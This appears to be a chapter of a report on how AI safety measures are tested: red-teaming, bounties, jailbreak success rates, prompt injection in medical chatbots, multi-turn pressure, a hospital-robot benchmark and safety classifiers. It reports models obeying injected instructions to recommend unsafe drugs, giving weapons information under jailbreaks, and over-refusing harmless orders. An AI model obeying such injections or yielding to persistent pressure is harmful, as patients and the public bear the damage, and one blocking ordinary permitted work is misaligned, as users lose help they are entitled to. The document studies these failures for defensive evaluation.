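These strong results weaken the objection that a model can be safe only if it refuses many innocent people. On its own, Fable 5 did better than Opus 5 on both measures. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it also said the model had a high rate of harmless replies and one of the lowest rates of over-refusal among recent models.

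The table also shows how much refusals depend on context. Fable 5.1 has the same weights in both tests, yet the system prompt cut its rate of harmful replies from 5.33% to 0.47%. The prompt could not have made so much difference if training had removed the knowledge behind those replies. It also raised the over-refusal rate for all four models, so some tension between safety and helpfulness remains even where both figures are good.

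Newer models do not improve on every test, even when the company puts great effort into safety training. Without the system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmful replies to single requests more often than any of the three older models in the table. The difference is small and partly due to strict grading of drug advice. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2.

Long conversations are a harder test because the model has to keep applying a judgement as the subject shifts. Anthropic had another Claude model play users who gradually steered the discussion towards harm. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 performed about as well as Mythos 5 overall but worse on biological weapons, violent extremism, and tracking and surveillance. Reviewers noticed that it sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, but it still declined to give the most dangerous practical steps. The system prompt and the company's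 other safeguards reduced these problems.

A rate of 99.53% is also less reassuring given how heavily people use chatbots. If users sent a million harmful requests like those in the test, about 4,700 replies would count as harmful before any other safeguard acted. Many of those replies might be trivial, and real requests will differ from the test set. But the people most determined to get an answer can look for the contexts in which refusals are weakest.

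Refusal training lowers the rate of harmful answers, often by a great deal, but does not rule them out. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% for misconduct in the dilemmas, the best result Kutasov and colleagues found, but they describe this as "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations". Anthropic judges that the model underlying Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, so the public version supplements refusals with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology.

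## How weaknesses are found and how success is counted

Developers cannot list in advance the inputs that refusal training will miss, so they ask people to search for them. Red-teaming is an authorised attempt to make a system fail so that developers can fix its weaknesses. Red-teamers include contracted biologists, government staff and members of the public competing for prizes. Journalists and security firms run similar tests on their own initiative. These groups see different parts of a system and rarely count success in the same way.

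### Experts invited before release

OpenAI invited outside specialists to test an early version of GPT-4 before announcing the model in March 2023. One was Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who studies how AI could affect the risk of unintended conflict. Kahn spent about 10 hours testing the model directly, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023), though a determined user can spend far longer.

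Some outside testers now see much more of the system. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, describes one such test in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received access to OpenAI's model on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI sent updated versions on 6 November, SecureBio submitted its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 17 November.

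OpenAI supplied several variants of the same model. Some had the full safeguards that customers would get, and one had its biological classifiers switched off. Another, which OpenAI never released, had neither the classifiers nor the model's own biological safeguards. With these, testers can tell which safeguard is stopping a request, which an ordinary user cannot do.

The comparison showed that, with the classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused the requests in one of SecureBio's benchmarks, unlike earlier OpenAI models tested the same way. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI provided an updated variant that refused every request in the set. The variants with full safeguards had refused these requests all along, so testing only the finished product would have missed the problem.

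FAR.AI, another nonprofit, also reports its findings to developers. In its 2025 newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, it says it found critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, then worked with both companies to reduce the risks.

Confidentiality can keep the public from learning much about such work. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, tested an unreleased chatbot for an AI company in the summer of 2025 and was shaken by its detailed answers about a biological attack. He told The New York Times, in *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, that a confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the product. The company added some safeguards after his tests, but he thought they were insufficient. Outsiders cannot check his judgement or the company's without knowing which chatbot he tested.

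### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) works with leading developers to test their safeguards. Its staff pose as attackers and try to extract answers that break a company's rules. They focus on universal jailbreaks. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* describes their work with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and with Anthropic.

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A success rate of 100% would not show whether safeguards had improved, so AISI also measures how long its experts take to find a jailbreak. It tested safeguards against biological misuse in two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first system. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would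 need far longer.

Progress was uneven. AISI often found it much easier to jailbreak the same systems on subjects other than biology, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. AISI attributes stronger safeguards mainly to the effort companies put into them.

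FAR.AI measures an attacker's effort in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of jailbreaking each of four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates ranged from less than $300 to more than $14,000. Time and money are useful measures when nearly every system eventually fails, but both depend on the testers' skill.

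### Bounties and competitions

A bounty pays outsiders to find weaknesses. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that could get answers to all ten of its test questions about biological and chemical harm. It vetted applicants and required them to sign non-disclosure agreements. In such a programme, the company sets the questions, judges the answers and receives the jailbreak privately. Anthropic has also used bounties to test its classifiers.

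Bounties can attract people a company would not have thought to hire. But a paid bounty shows little about how often attacks succeed unless the company also publishes how many people tried and for how long. An unclaimed bounty is also hard to interpret, because the safeguards may have held or the reward may have been too small to interest the best attackers.

Blocking only the winning jailbreak may leave most others working. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* cites research by one of its writers, who found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

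The security company Gray Swan runs public red-teaming competitions and uses the attacks they produce to test new models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 of these competitions and 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. Competitors contribute a variety of attacks that a small team would struggle to invent.

### Automated tests

In an automated test, a program sends a stored set of prompts to a model and records the replies, which another language model often grades. This makes it practical to test every new release in the same way. Gray Swan has measured the biological and chemical safeguards of 54 models, and it keeps its test items private so that they don't enter training data. It reports the chance that one attempt breaks a safeguard. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, that chance was 6.2% for biological weapons and 5.7% for chemical weapons.

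MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduced an early version of a shared industry benchmark. Its main measure, the "Resilience Gap", is the difference between a system's safety score on ordinary prompts and its score under attack. A system can therefore have a small gap either because it resists jailbreaks or because it already answers many harmful requests without them.

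Automated tests are also easy to repeat after a model's release. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark has 542 prompts written by specialists with doctoral-level expertise, ranging from the most dangerous topics, which SecureBio thinks developers should restrict, to harmless biology that should be open to everyone. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days, so a score from launch day may not describe the product a month later. Most models' scores were stable between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%.

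A stored set contains only attacks somebody has already thought of, whereas human testers can respond to what the model does and try something new.

### The New York Times transcripts

In April 2026, The New York Times described more than a dozen chatbot conversations that scientists had shared with its reporters. Some came from Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. The conversations, with publicly available versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, included advice on making or spreading biological agents. The reporters showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity.

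One reviewer, Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, thought some of the proposed strategies were realistic. Another, the bioweapons expert Jens Kuhn, thought some of the logistical detail could help skilled biologists refine a plan. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google replied that the conversations were not detailed enough to let someone cause harm. Google's biologists judged that its chatbot's answers were public information and harmless.

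Worried scientists selected the conversations that the reviewers read, and The New York Times did not report how many other attempts had failed, so a success rate cannot be calculated from the transcripts.

The reporters also tried a standard jailbreak, and ChatGPT then discussed details of a lethal virus. Publication can push a company to respond publicly when private reports might not. Google told the newspaper that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions.

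### The NBC News tests

NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) describes a more systematic test and does report rates. Reporters used a single jailbreak on several OpenAI models and obtained hundreds of responses containing instructions related to weapons. Their examples of forbidden questions also included bank fraud, so the percentages below are not rates for biology alone.

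| Model | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% |
| o4-mini | 93% |
| Two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | 243 of 250, or 97.2% |

NBC News gave no totals for GPT-5 mini and o4-mini, so readers cannot tell how precise those two percentages are. The zero for GPT-5 is also uncertain. If the tests were independent, a model that complied 14% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of refusing 20 times in a row.

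GPT-5's result covered only part of what a ChatGPT user might encounter. The service switched people to GPT-5 mini after a certain number of messages, so someone who kept using it could reach a model that responded differently to the same jailbreak.

The reporters also tried the jailbreak on models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and all declined to provide weapons instructions. The failure of one method is much weaker evidence that a model resists jailbreaks than a long, unsuccessful search by people trying many methods.

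Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed 10 answers about biological weapons from gpt-oss-120b. Individual steps often appeared correct, but they seemed to come from different sources and would probably not work together. The 97.2% rate therefore measures how often the models complied and includes answers that might have been useless.

The reporters sent their findings to OpenAI, which had invited reports of vulnerabilities that August. They did not publish the jailbreak because OpenAI appeared not to have fixed it in several of the models.

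### The Cisco tests

In July 2026, Cisco researchers were reported to have obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns (a turn is one message and its reply). The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which draws on The Wall Street Journal, does not give the number of conversations or questions the researchers tried, so a success rate cannot be calculated from it.

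The Next Web also reported success rates of 8% to 88% across 15 models, and its headline linked the higher figure to questions about biological weapons. Those figures match the results of a broader study that Cisco had published in May. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 models from five companies on subjects that included hate speech, profanity and murder. The 88% is one model's rate across all the subjects tested.

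Conley and Chang sent each model 2,006 single prompts, 30,090 in total. They also made 6,986 attacks in longer conversations, where the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. Depending on the model, 2.19% to 64.91% of the single prompts succeeded, as did 7.89% to 88.30% of the attacks in longer conversations. Conley and Chang tested the models through the interfaces that programmers use and did not test finished products with their own system prompts and filters.

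The researchers deliberately included prompts that were likely to succeed, and they warn against treating the results as estimates of how often misuse occurs in the real world. Cisco also has a commercial interest. In a blog post about the study, it argues that companies need protection outside the model and mentions its own product, AI Defense. This interest is a reason to look closely at the study's design, though other testers have also found failures in many models.

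### Why the rates cannot be compared

An attack success rate is a fraction, and studies differ in what they count in the numerator and the denominator. The denominator might be the number of prompts, questions, attacks or whole conversations.

The Cisco study shows how much it can matter whether success is counted per attack or per conversation. It made 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks in 97 conversations for each model. If 52 of a model's attacks succeeded, its success rate per attack would be about 11%. The share of its conversations with at least one success could range from about 11%, if the successes were packed into as few conversations as possible, to 54%, if each came in a different conversation.

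Attacks can succeed more or less often when they are spread over several turns. In Conley and Chang's tests, attacks on one OpenAI model succeeded 2.74% of the time with single prompts and 24.68% of the time in longer conversations. For an Amazon model, the rate fell from 34.05% to 7.89%. The single-prompt and longer-conversation tests did not use the same attacks, so the extra turns may not explain the whole difference.

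A model's settings also affect the results. One model's rate in longer conversations fell from 88.30% to 43.47% when the researchers turned on its reasoning mode. A reader who sees only the model's name might not know which version a study tested.

Someone also has to decide whether each answer counts as a success. An expert can spot a plausible mistake, but reading technical answers is slow, and Batalis reviewed only 10 of the hundreds that NBC News collected. An automated grader can score thousands, but it may mark a confident but wrong answer as correct. Conley and Chang used yes-or-no labels that Cisco had already assigned, and do not say how many came from people and how many from software.

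Partial refusals are particularly hard to score. In one of the transcripts in The New York Times, ChatGPT declined to help with a type of calculation because it would be too easy to misuse, then carried out a version of it. A grader looking for a refusal could mark that response as safe, while one looking for forbidden content could mark it as a failure.

Studies also differ on whether an answer must be correct to count as a success. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 forbidden questions, and an expert finds that only 10 of the answers are accurate. The success rate is 40% if the study counts compliance and 10% if it counts correct answers, and both are legitimate measures. AISI cautions that its measure of compliance does not capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

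For single prompts, the largest margin of error in the Cisco study was about two percentage points either way. That margin accounts for chance variation from using a limited sample, but not for the choice of prompts, the settings or the grader's mistakes. Comparisons are most informative when the same team runs the same test on each model, but even then the results may not hold for other attacks.

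### What happens when someone keeps trying

A low success rate can give a false sense of security because an attacker needs only one success. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, which means that the result of one does not affect the chances of the others. The chance that a single attempt fails is 0.99. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.37, so at least one succeeds about 63% of the time. For a success chance of p and n attempts, the formula is

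1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts and a 95% chance in about 300. At 6.2%, the biological figure for Gemini 4 Neon, an even chance would take 11 attempts.

Real attempts are rarely independent. The 1% might be an average over many questions, with the model always answering one question in a hundred and never answering the others. In that case, 100 attempts at a randomly chosen question would still have only a 1% chance of getting at least one answer. In a less extreme case, half the questions might have a 2% chance per attempt and the other half no chance. The chance of getting at least one answer in 100 attempts would then be about 43%.

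Attackers can also do better than the formula predicts, because they learn from refusals. If the chance of success per attempt rises from 1% to 2% after the first 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 rises from 63% to about 78%. Attackers can also learn from each other, so once somebody shares a working universal jailbreak, the next person may succeed on the first try.

This is why limits and bans help. Under the original assumptions, a limit of 10 attempts cuts the chance of success to just under 10%. A ban can work even if the company misses most of the warning signs. Suppose each failed attempt has a one-in-ten chance of getting the user's account closed. The user then has about a 9% chance of succeeding before the ban, however many attempts they had planned. But with ten accounts the chance returns to about 62%, so a ban is much more effective if the person cannot open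 another account.

OpenAI told NBC News that it might ban a user who repeatedly asks questions that seem designed to cause harm, but a ban can come after the user already has the information. After OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, hundreds of users began asking it about poisons and biological weapons, according to The Next Web. OpenAI banned their accounts, but experts who examined some of the conversations judged ChatGPT's answers dangerously accurate.

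None of this applies to a downloaded open-weight model, because its developer never sees the failed attempts.

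## Manipulated medical advice: what tests of health chatbots show

When a health chatbot gives unsafe advice, the person likely to be harmed is the patient who trusts it, whether a third party tampered with the conversation or the patient kept asking after the chatbot refused.

### Advice altered by a third party

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated prompt injection in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*. They wrote 12 clinical scenarios, covering complaints such as diabetes, toothache and an infection in pregnancy. In each, a scripted patient describes a problem, asks for treatment and later asks whether the treatment is safe.

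The researchers ran every scenario on each of three small, inexpensive models, three times with hidden instructions added to the patient's message and three times without them. This produced 108 manipulated dialogues and 108 controls. The models recommended the unsafe treatment in 102 of the manipulated dialogues (94.4%) and in four of the controls (3.7%). In most cases the unsafe advice remained in the final reply, after the patient had asked about safety.

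| Model | Unsafe main recommendation | Still unsafe in the final reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |

The 94.4% success rate covers all 108 manipulated dialogues, although Milton's *AI chatbot health advice is vulnerable to deliberately malicious prompts* applies it only to moderate- and high-risk cases. The study reports success in 27 of 27 moderate-harm cases, 42 of 45 high-harm cases (93.3%) and 33 of 36 extremely high-harm cases (91.7%). The last two totals do not match its list of scenarios, which has four high-harm and five extremely high-harm scenarios. At nine manipulated dialogues each, these would make 36 and 45 cases. The two rates may therefore be swapped, but they are so close that the conclusion would not change.

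In October 2025 the team tested three leading models on one of the most dangerous scenarios, involving a pregnant patient and a drug that causes severe birth defects. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five of their runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four out of five. None of them recommended it without the prompt injection. Five runs per model is a very small sample, since a model that recommended the drug 55% of the time would still do so in all five runs about once in 20. But the results are enough to show that the weakness was not confined to cheap models.

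The simulation has other limits. The 108 manipulated dialogues came from only 12 scenarios, so they are closer to 12 tests repeated nine times than to 108 separate tests. No clinician checked the advice before the simulated patient received it. The control dialogues were scored for only one specific unsafe recommendation per scenario, so their low rate does not mean that the other advice was good. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes an audit of five chatbots in February 2025. The audit involved no third party, but its questions were designed to lead the chatbots towards misinformation.

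The follow-up test also assumed that the attacker had already planted malicious code in the patient's browser. Someone with that much access could presumably also change the chatbot's reply on the screen, and no training of the model would prevent it. Planting hostile text in a web page or a medical record would require less access, but Lee and colleagues did not test that route. Their results show how models behave once an injection reaches them, but do not estimate how often that happens to real patients.

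### How the medical benchmarks differ

Other researchers have built benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a method of scoring the answers. *MedRiskEval* (Corbeil, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks by user, because a doctor who wants help with something unethical poses a different problem from a patient who wants a diagnosis. Earlier benchmarks had concentrated on clinicians, so *MedRiskEval* added 466 questions from the patient's side, covering harmful advice, misdiagnosis, unlicensed practice, misinformation and discrimination. *MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) extends each of those questions into a four-turn conversation in which a simulated patient keeps pressing.

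*CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 languages and tests resistance to jailbreaks in one of its 18 tasks. Other tasks test privacy, bias and factual accuracy. Two more benchmarks deal with medical ethics in a particular country. *Ethical Risks in Deploying Large Language Models* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) covers eight themes chosen for China, including organ trading, medical bribery and commercial surrogacy, while *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is based on 67 guidelines of the Japan Medical Association. The MedHarm benchmark, from *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on answers that could lead directly to physical injury.

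| Benchmark | Size | Grader | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedRiskEval, 2025 version (Corbeil and colleagues) | 466 patient questions, plus existing tests for clinicians and general users | GPT-4o | MediPhi, a set of small medical models from 2025 |
| CLINIC (Ghosh and colleagues) | 28,800 items, 13 models | GPT-4o for jailbreaks | Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 |
| MultiTurnPSB (Sheoran and Hao) | 466 conversations | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini |
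| Chinese medical ethics (Huang and colleagues) | 24 conversations for each of seven models | A seven-level scale of harm and helpfulness | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| JMedEthicBench (Liu and colleagues) | 2,345 conversations, 22 models | DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 |
| MedHarm (Li and colleagues) | 1,100 questions, 15 models | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro |

None of these models is still among the best available, and none of the benchmarks includes GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or the Gemini 4 family. The smaller open-weight models tested may still matter, because a hospital or start-up that has built a product on one has no particular reason to replace it when a new flagship appears.

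Language models wrote many of the questions and graded most of the answers. In *MultiTurnPSB*, the same model, GPT-4o-mini, played the persistent patient and judged the replies, which Sheoran and Hao acknowledge could have made the scoring lenient. Liu and colleagues compared two graders. The graders' scores for single replies agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their average scores for whole models agreed almost perfectly (0.975). Automated grading may therefore be good enough to rank models, but its scores for single replies are less reliable.

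Two experienced health professionals rated samples of the CLINIC questions, and 22 native speakers reviewed the translations. Human experts reviewed a subset of the MedHarm replies.

The benchmarks also define failure differently, which makes their success rates even harder to compare. MedRiskEval can penalise a chatbot for an overconfident diagnosis that no developer set out to block. The Chinese benchmark counts it as a failure if a chatbot helps identify the sex of a fetus for non-medical reasons, which Chinese law forbids but many other countries allow.

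### Harmful orders to a hospital robot

A model's bad answer is more dangerous when a robot acts on it. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) had 72 models control a simulated robot in a room with three patients, a nurse and medical equipment. Each model received one instruction at a time and could either refuse or return a plan built from a set of 11 skills, such as moving to a place or picking something up.

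The 270 harmful instructions fell into nine categories, including theft of supplies, breaches of privacy and delays to emergency care. The researchers used no jailbreak, so the test measured whether a model would refuse a direct instruction. They used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each response broke the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

The 72 models broke the rules in 54.4% of cases on average, with rates ranging from 6.3% for the best model to 98.1% for the worst, and 37 of them broke the rules more than half the time. They refused orders involving theft or physical destruction more reliably than orders to delay emergency care or change a device's settings, which can look like routine clinical commands. A clinician might have a good reason to give some of those orders.

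Newer models did better, and so did larger ones among the open-weight models whose size is public. The median violation rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight models. Nakao and Takemoto point out that this is awkward for hospitals, because privacy rules often discourage them from sending patients' data to an outside company. To run a model on its own computers, a hospital needs an open-weight model it can download.

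A robot that refused every order would get a perfect safety score, so the researchers also tested the models on harmless instructions. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite each harmful instruction as a harmless one of similar length and structure. The models refused 11.9% of these on average, and 44 of the 72 refused fewer than 10%. Safety and over-refusal had no significant link across the models, so the safest models were not simply refusing everything.

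Within the Claude and Gemini families (seven models each), however, the versions that broke fewer rules tended to refuse more harmless orders. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of them, which would make it hard to use on a ward.

The test covers models released up to April 2026, including GPT-5.4 and the Gemini 3.1 series, and all the leading developers have since released newer ones. The models were also run without extended reasoning wherever possible, although many of them normally use it. Nakao and Takemoto suspect that requiring replies in a strict machine-readable format weakens refusals. If they are right, how a model behaves as a chatbot may be a poor guide to how it would control a robot.

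### Whether medical training makes a model safer

Developers make medical models by fine-tuning a general one, which means training it further on material such as clinical questions and answers. This training might make a model better at recognising danger, and the fairest test is to compare each medical model with the general model it came from.

Nakao and Takemoto compared medical models with their general counterparts in 14 pairs. The medical version broke fewer rules in seven pairs, and the average improvement was 3.4 percentage points, well within what chance could produce. Results differed widely between developers. The UltraMedical models were safer than their general counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. Of two MedGemma models from Google, the larger was safer than its counterpart and the smaller was less safe.

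Li and colleagues found the opposite for UltraMedical. On MedHarm, the general model Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of questions unsafely, and its UltraMedical version answered 61.2% unsafely. The different starting points may explain some of the conflict. Every Llama model in the robot test broke the rules more than 60% of the time, which left plenty of room for improvement, while the general Llama had almost none on MedHarm. A medical model might also break fewer rules in the robot test because it is worse at producing usable commands, which the violation rate alone would not show.

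The damage on MedHarm was avoidable. Two other medical models built on Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 4.8% and 23.9% of the questions. The Aloe version of Qwen2.5 7B, a different general model, gave unsafe answers to 22.6%, only slightly more than the original's 20.7%.

In the Japanese benchmark, which used a smaller sample, two medical models also scored lower for safety than the Qwen3 models they were built on. Liu and colleagues scored replies from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). The smaller medical model scored 4.50, compared with 5.60 for its original, and the larger scored 4.85, compared with 6.40.

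The safety of a chatbot's answer can also depend on who is asking. *Medical Red Teaming Protocol of Language Models* (Corbeil, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of MedRiskEval, compared Llama 3 with a medical version called Med42 on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher scores are worse and policy violations begin at 3. Med42 had a better average than Llama 3 on patients' questions (2.0 versus 2.2) but a worse one on unethical requests from clinicians (1.82 versus 1.57). Corbeil and colleagues suggest that extra medical knowledge helps a model avoid misinformation and overconfident diagnoses. That knowledge does not necessarily make the model better at refusing clinicians' unethical requests.

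The researchers, several of whom work at Microsoft, also tested the company's MediPhi models. The average score on clinicians' requests rose from 1.46 for the general model to 1.99 for the most heavily trained medical version, a change the researchers describe as minimal. Some answers can still break the rules when the average is below 3.

The most likely reason for the losses is that medical training examples mostly show a model answering clinical questions fully and include few refusals, which can unintentionally weaken the model's tendency to refuse. Nakao and Takemoto take the better results as a sign that developers can avoid this by designing the training with safety in mind. Buyers cannot assume that developers have done so, and a medical label is not a reliable guide to how a model will handle a dangerous request.

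### Whether safety holds in long conversations

A patient who gets a refusal can ask again. Sheoran and Hao had GPT-4o-mini play such a patient in conversations with two other models. GPT-4.1-mini gave unsafe replies to 34.8% of the opening questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. By the fourth turn, GPT-4.1-mini's rate had risen to 78.8% and Claude's had fallen to 4.1%. Almost all of GPT-4.1-mini's increase came at the second turn, when the simulated patient first pressed for an answer.

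Claude's replies also became more likely to point out the manipulation, rising from 0.9% of first turns to 38.8% of fourth turns. But the unsafe rate depended on which model played the patient. At the second turn, it was 49.4% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself played the patient and 28.3% when GPT-4o-mini did.

The later turns of that second experiment are unusable, because Claude refused to write more than half of the final messages and the software sent its refusals to the model under test as if they came from the patient. This made the model look safer than it was. Other automated tests could have the same flaw if they use a safety-trained model as the attacker and nobody reads the transcripts.

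"Unsafe" covers a wide range of replies in these figures. Before any pressure, GPT-4.1-mini failed on 69.7% of the questions about diagnosis, mostly through overconfidence. The more worrying change was on questions about harmful medical advice, where its failure rate rose from 6.1% to 61.6%. The highest final rate, 89.0%, was for discrimination, though none of those replies was a complete violation.

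Huang and colleagues tested seven models in Chinese between August and November 2025 and found an even larger gap between direct questions and adversarial conversations. The models gave almost no harmful answers to direct questions, but 138 of their 168 responses (82.1%) in adversarial conversations were harmful. Claude Sonnet 4 gave harmful responses in 38% of these conversations and GPT-5 in 63%, while the other five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, did so in 96% to 100%. The rates for the individual models imply about 143 harmful responses, slightly more than the reported 138, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison.

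The models resisted better when the researchers tried a similar approach on bomb-making. Huang and colleagues think this is because bombs are clearly dangerous and appear often in safety training, while breaches of medical ethics take many forms and people disagree about them.

In the Japanese benchmark, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 in the first turn to 6.5 in the second and 5.5 in the third. Part of that fall comes from the design, because the conversations typically open with an innocent question and become more harmful. A high score at the start therefore shows little about resistance. Sheoran and Hao's conversations begin with the risky question, which makes their before-and-after comparison more informative. In the Japanese benchmark, however, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed above 9 throughout, while three of the medical models ended below 4.

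A good score on single questions does not predict how a model will behave under pressure. Longer conversations do not always weaken a model, and they did not weaken Claude Sonnet 4.5, so testers have to measure the effect for each model.

### Whether safety holds across languages

Models learn from far more text in some languages than in others, and safety training might be most limited where text is scarce. Ghosh and colleagues sorted their 15 languages into three groups by how much material exists. On most of their tasks, performance was best in the group with the most material and worst in the group with the least, but jailbreaks did not follow this pattern.

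| Model | Jailbreaks resisted: English, Hindi, Arabic and five others | Russian, Vietnamese, Bengali | Swahili, Hausa, Nepali, Somali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8% | 55.4% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.1% | 52.7% | 59.3% |
| UltraMedical | 38.7% | 34.8% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.9% | 24.3% | 24.3% |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 45.2% | 47.4% | 70.4% |

Five of the 13 models, including all three medical ones, resisted more jailbreaks in the languages with the least text than in those with the most. This may reflect poor language ability rather than caution. A very small model such as Qwen-2 1.5B could give a garbled or irrelevant reply in Somali, which a grader that sorts replies into safe and unsafe might count as safe. The proprietary models, which are more likely to understand the request, showed weaker resistance outside the group of languages with the most text.

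Even in the best-served languages, nearly a third of the jailbreaks succeeded against the strongest model. Liu and colleagues also found that the weaknesses of medical models appeared in both Japanese and English, so they attribute them to the models' safety training rather than the language. A hospital that serves patients in several languages would need to test its chatbot in each one, since these results give no way to predict how a model will perform in one language from how it performs in another.

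### Which defences helped

The easiest defence is to add text telling a model to behave responsibly. Nakao and Takemoto tested this on the 17 models that had broken the rules more than 80% of the time. The average violation rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%, a drop that is statistically significant but of little use in a hospital. The added text also made one small MedGemma model refuse 96.3% of harmless orders, up from 7.0%, so it could no longer do the job.

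A reminder may work better against honest mistakes. The Becker's Hospital Review article *AI chatbots spread medical misinformation, Mount Sinai finds* reports a 2025 study in which chatbots often accepted made-up medical terms and elaborated on them. They made fewer errors after the researchers added one sentence warning that the information might be inaccurate. Unlike the robot models, which had to disobey an order, these chatbots only had to question a detail.

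Sheoran and Hao obtained a much larger improvement with a classifier that read each of the patient's messages. When it detected a risk, it attached a note naming the type of risk and the behaviour expected of the model, and let the conversation continue. GPT-4.1-mini's unsafe rate at the fourth turn fell from 78.8% to 26.6%. At the second turn, where the model was most vulnerable, the rate was still 46.1%.

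The classifier helped even though it often misidentified the type of risk. By the fourth turn it identified the correct type only 48.5% of the time, but it rarely failed to detect a risk, and a note about the wrong danger still made the model respond more carefully.

The main obstacle to using the classifier is that it flagged 45 of 100 harmless prompts. A second classifier, based on Claude Sonnet, flagged 16 and was also more accurate, but the researchers did not use it in the full experiment. The harmless prompts were designed to look alarming, so the false-alarm rate among ordinary patients could well be lower. Sheoran and Hao nonetheless consider 45% unacceptable in a clinic, where a false alarm could delay an urgently needed answer.

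Li and colleagues tested four guardrail models on MedHarm. The guardrails stopped some dangerous answers, but they often blocked crudely and gave the patient no safe alternative. In medicine a bare refusal can itself do harm, for example when someone who has overdosed needs to be told to call for help immediately.

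## Filters that check the conversation

The classifier that Sheoran and Hao tested made a medical chatbot safer but flagged 45 of 100 harmless prompts. Companies that filter for biological and chemical weapons face the same trade-off across far more conversations, so even a false-alarm rate well below 1% can interrupt thousands of harmless ones. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two versions of its filter, from 2025 and 2026.

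### From written rules to training examples

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers, after a constitution that lists, in ordinary English, what a conversation may and may not contain. This constitution is separate from the one that sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to follow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from a version for chemical weapons. Its rules allow a chatbot to list common medications or explain high-school chemistry, but not to help someone acquire or purify restricted chemicals. The list of permitted subjects is essential because a classifier trained only on forbidden ones would tend to flag anything that resembled them.

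The developers then turn the rules into training examples. They use a helpful-only model, which has not been trained to refuse, to write requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. This gives the developers a large set of labelled examples without waiting for real users to ask about weapons.

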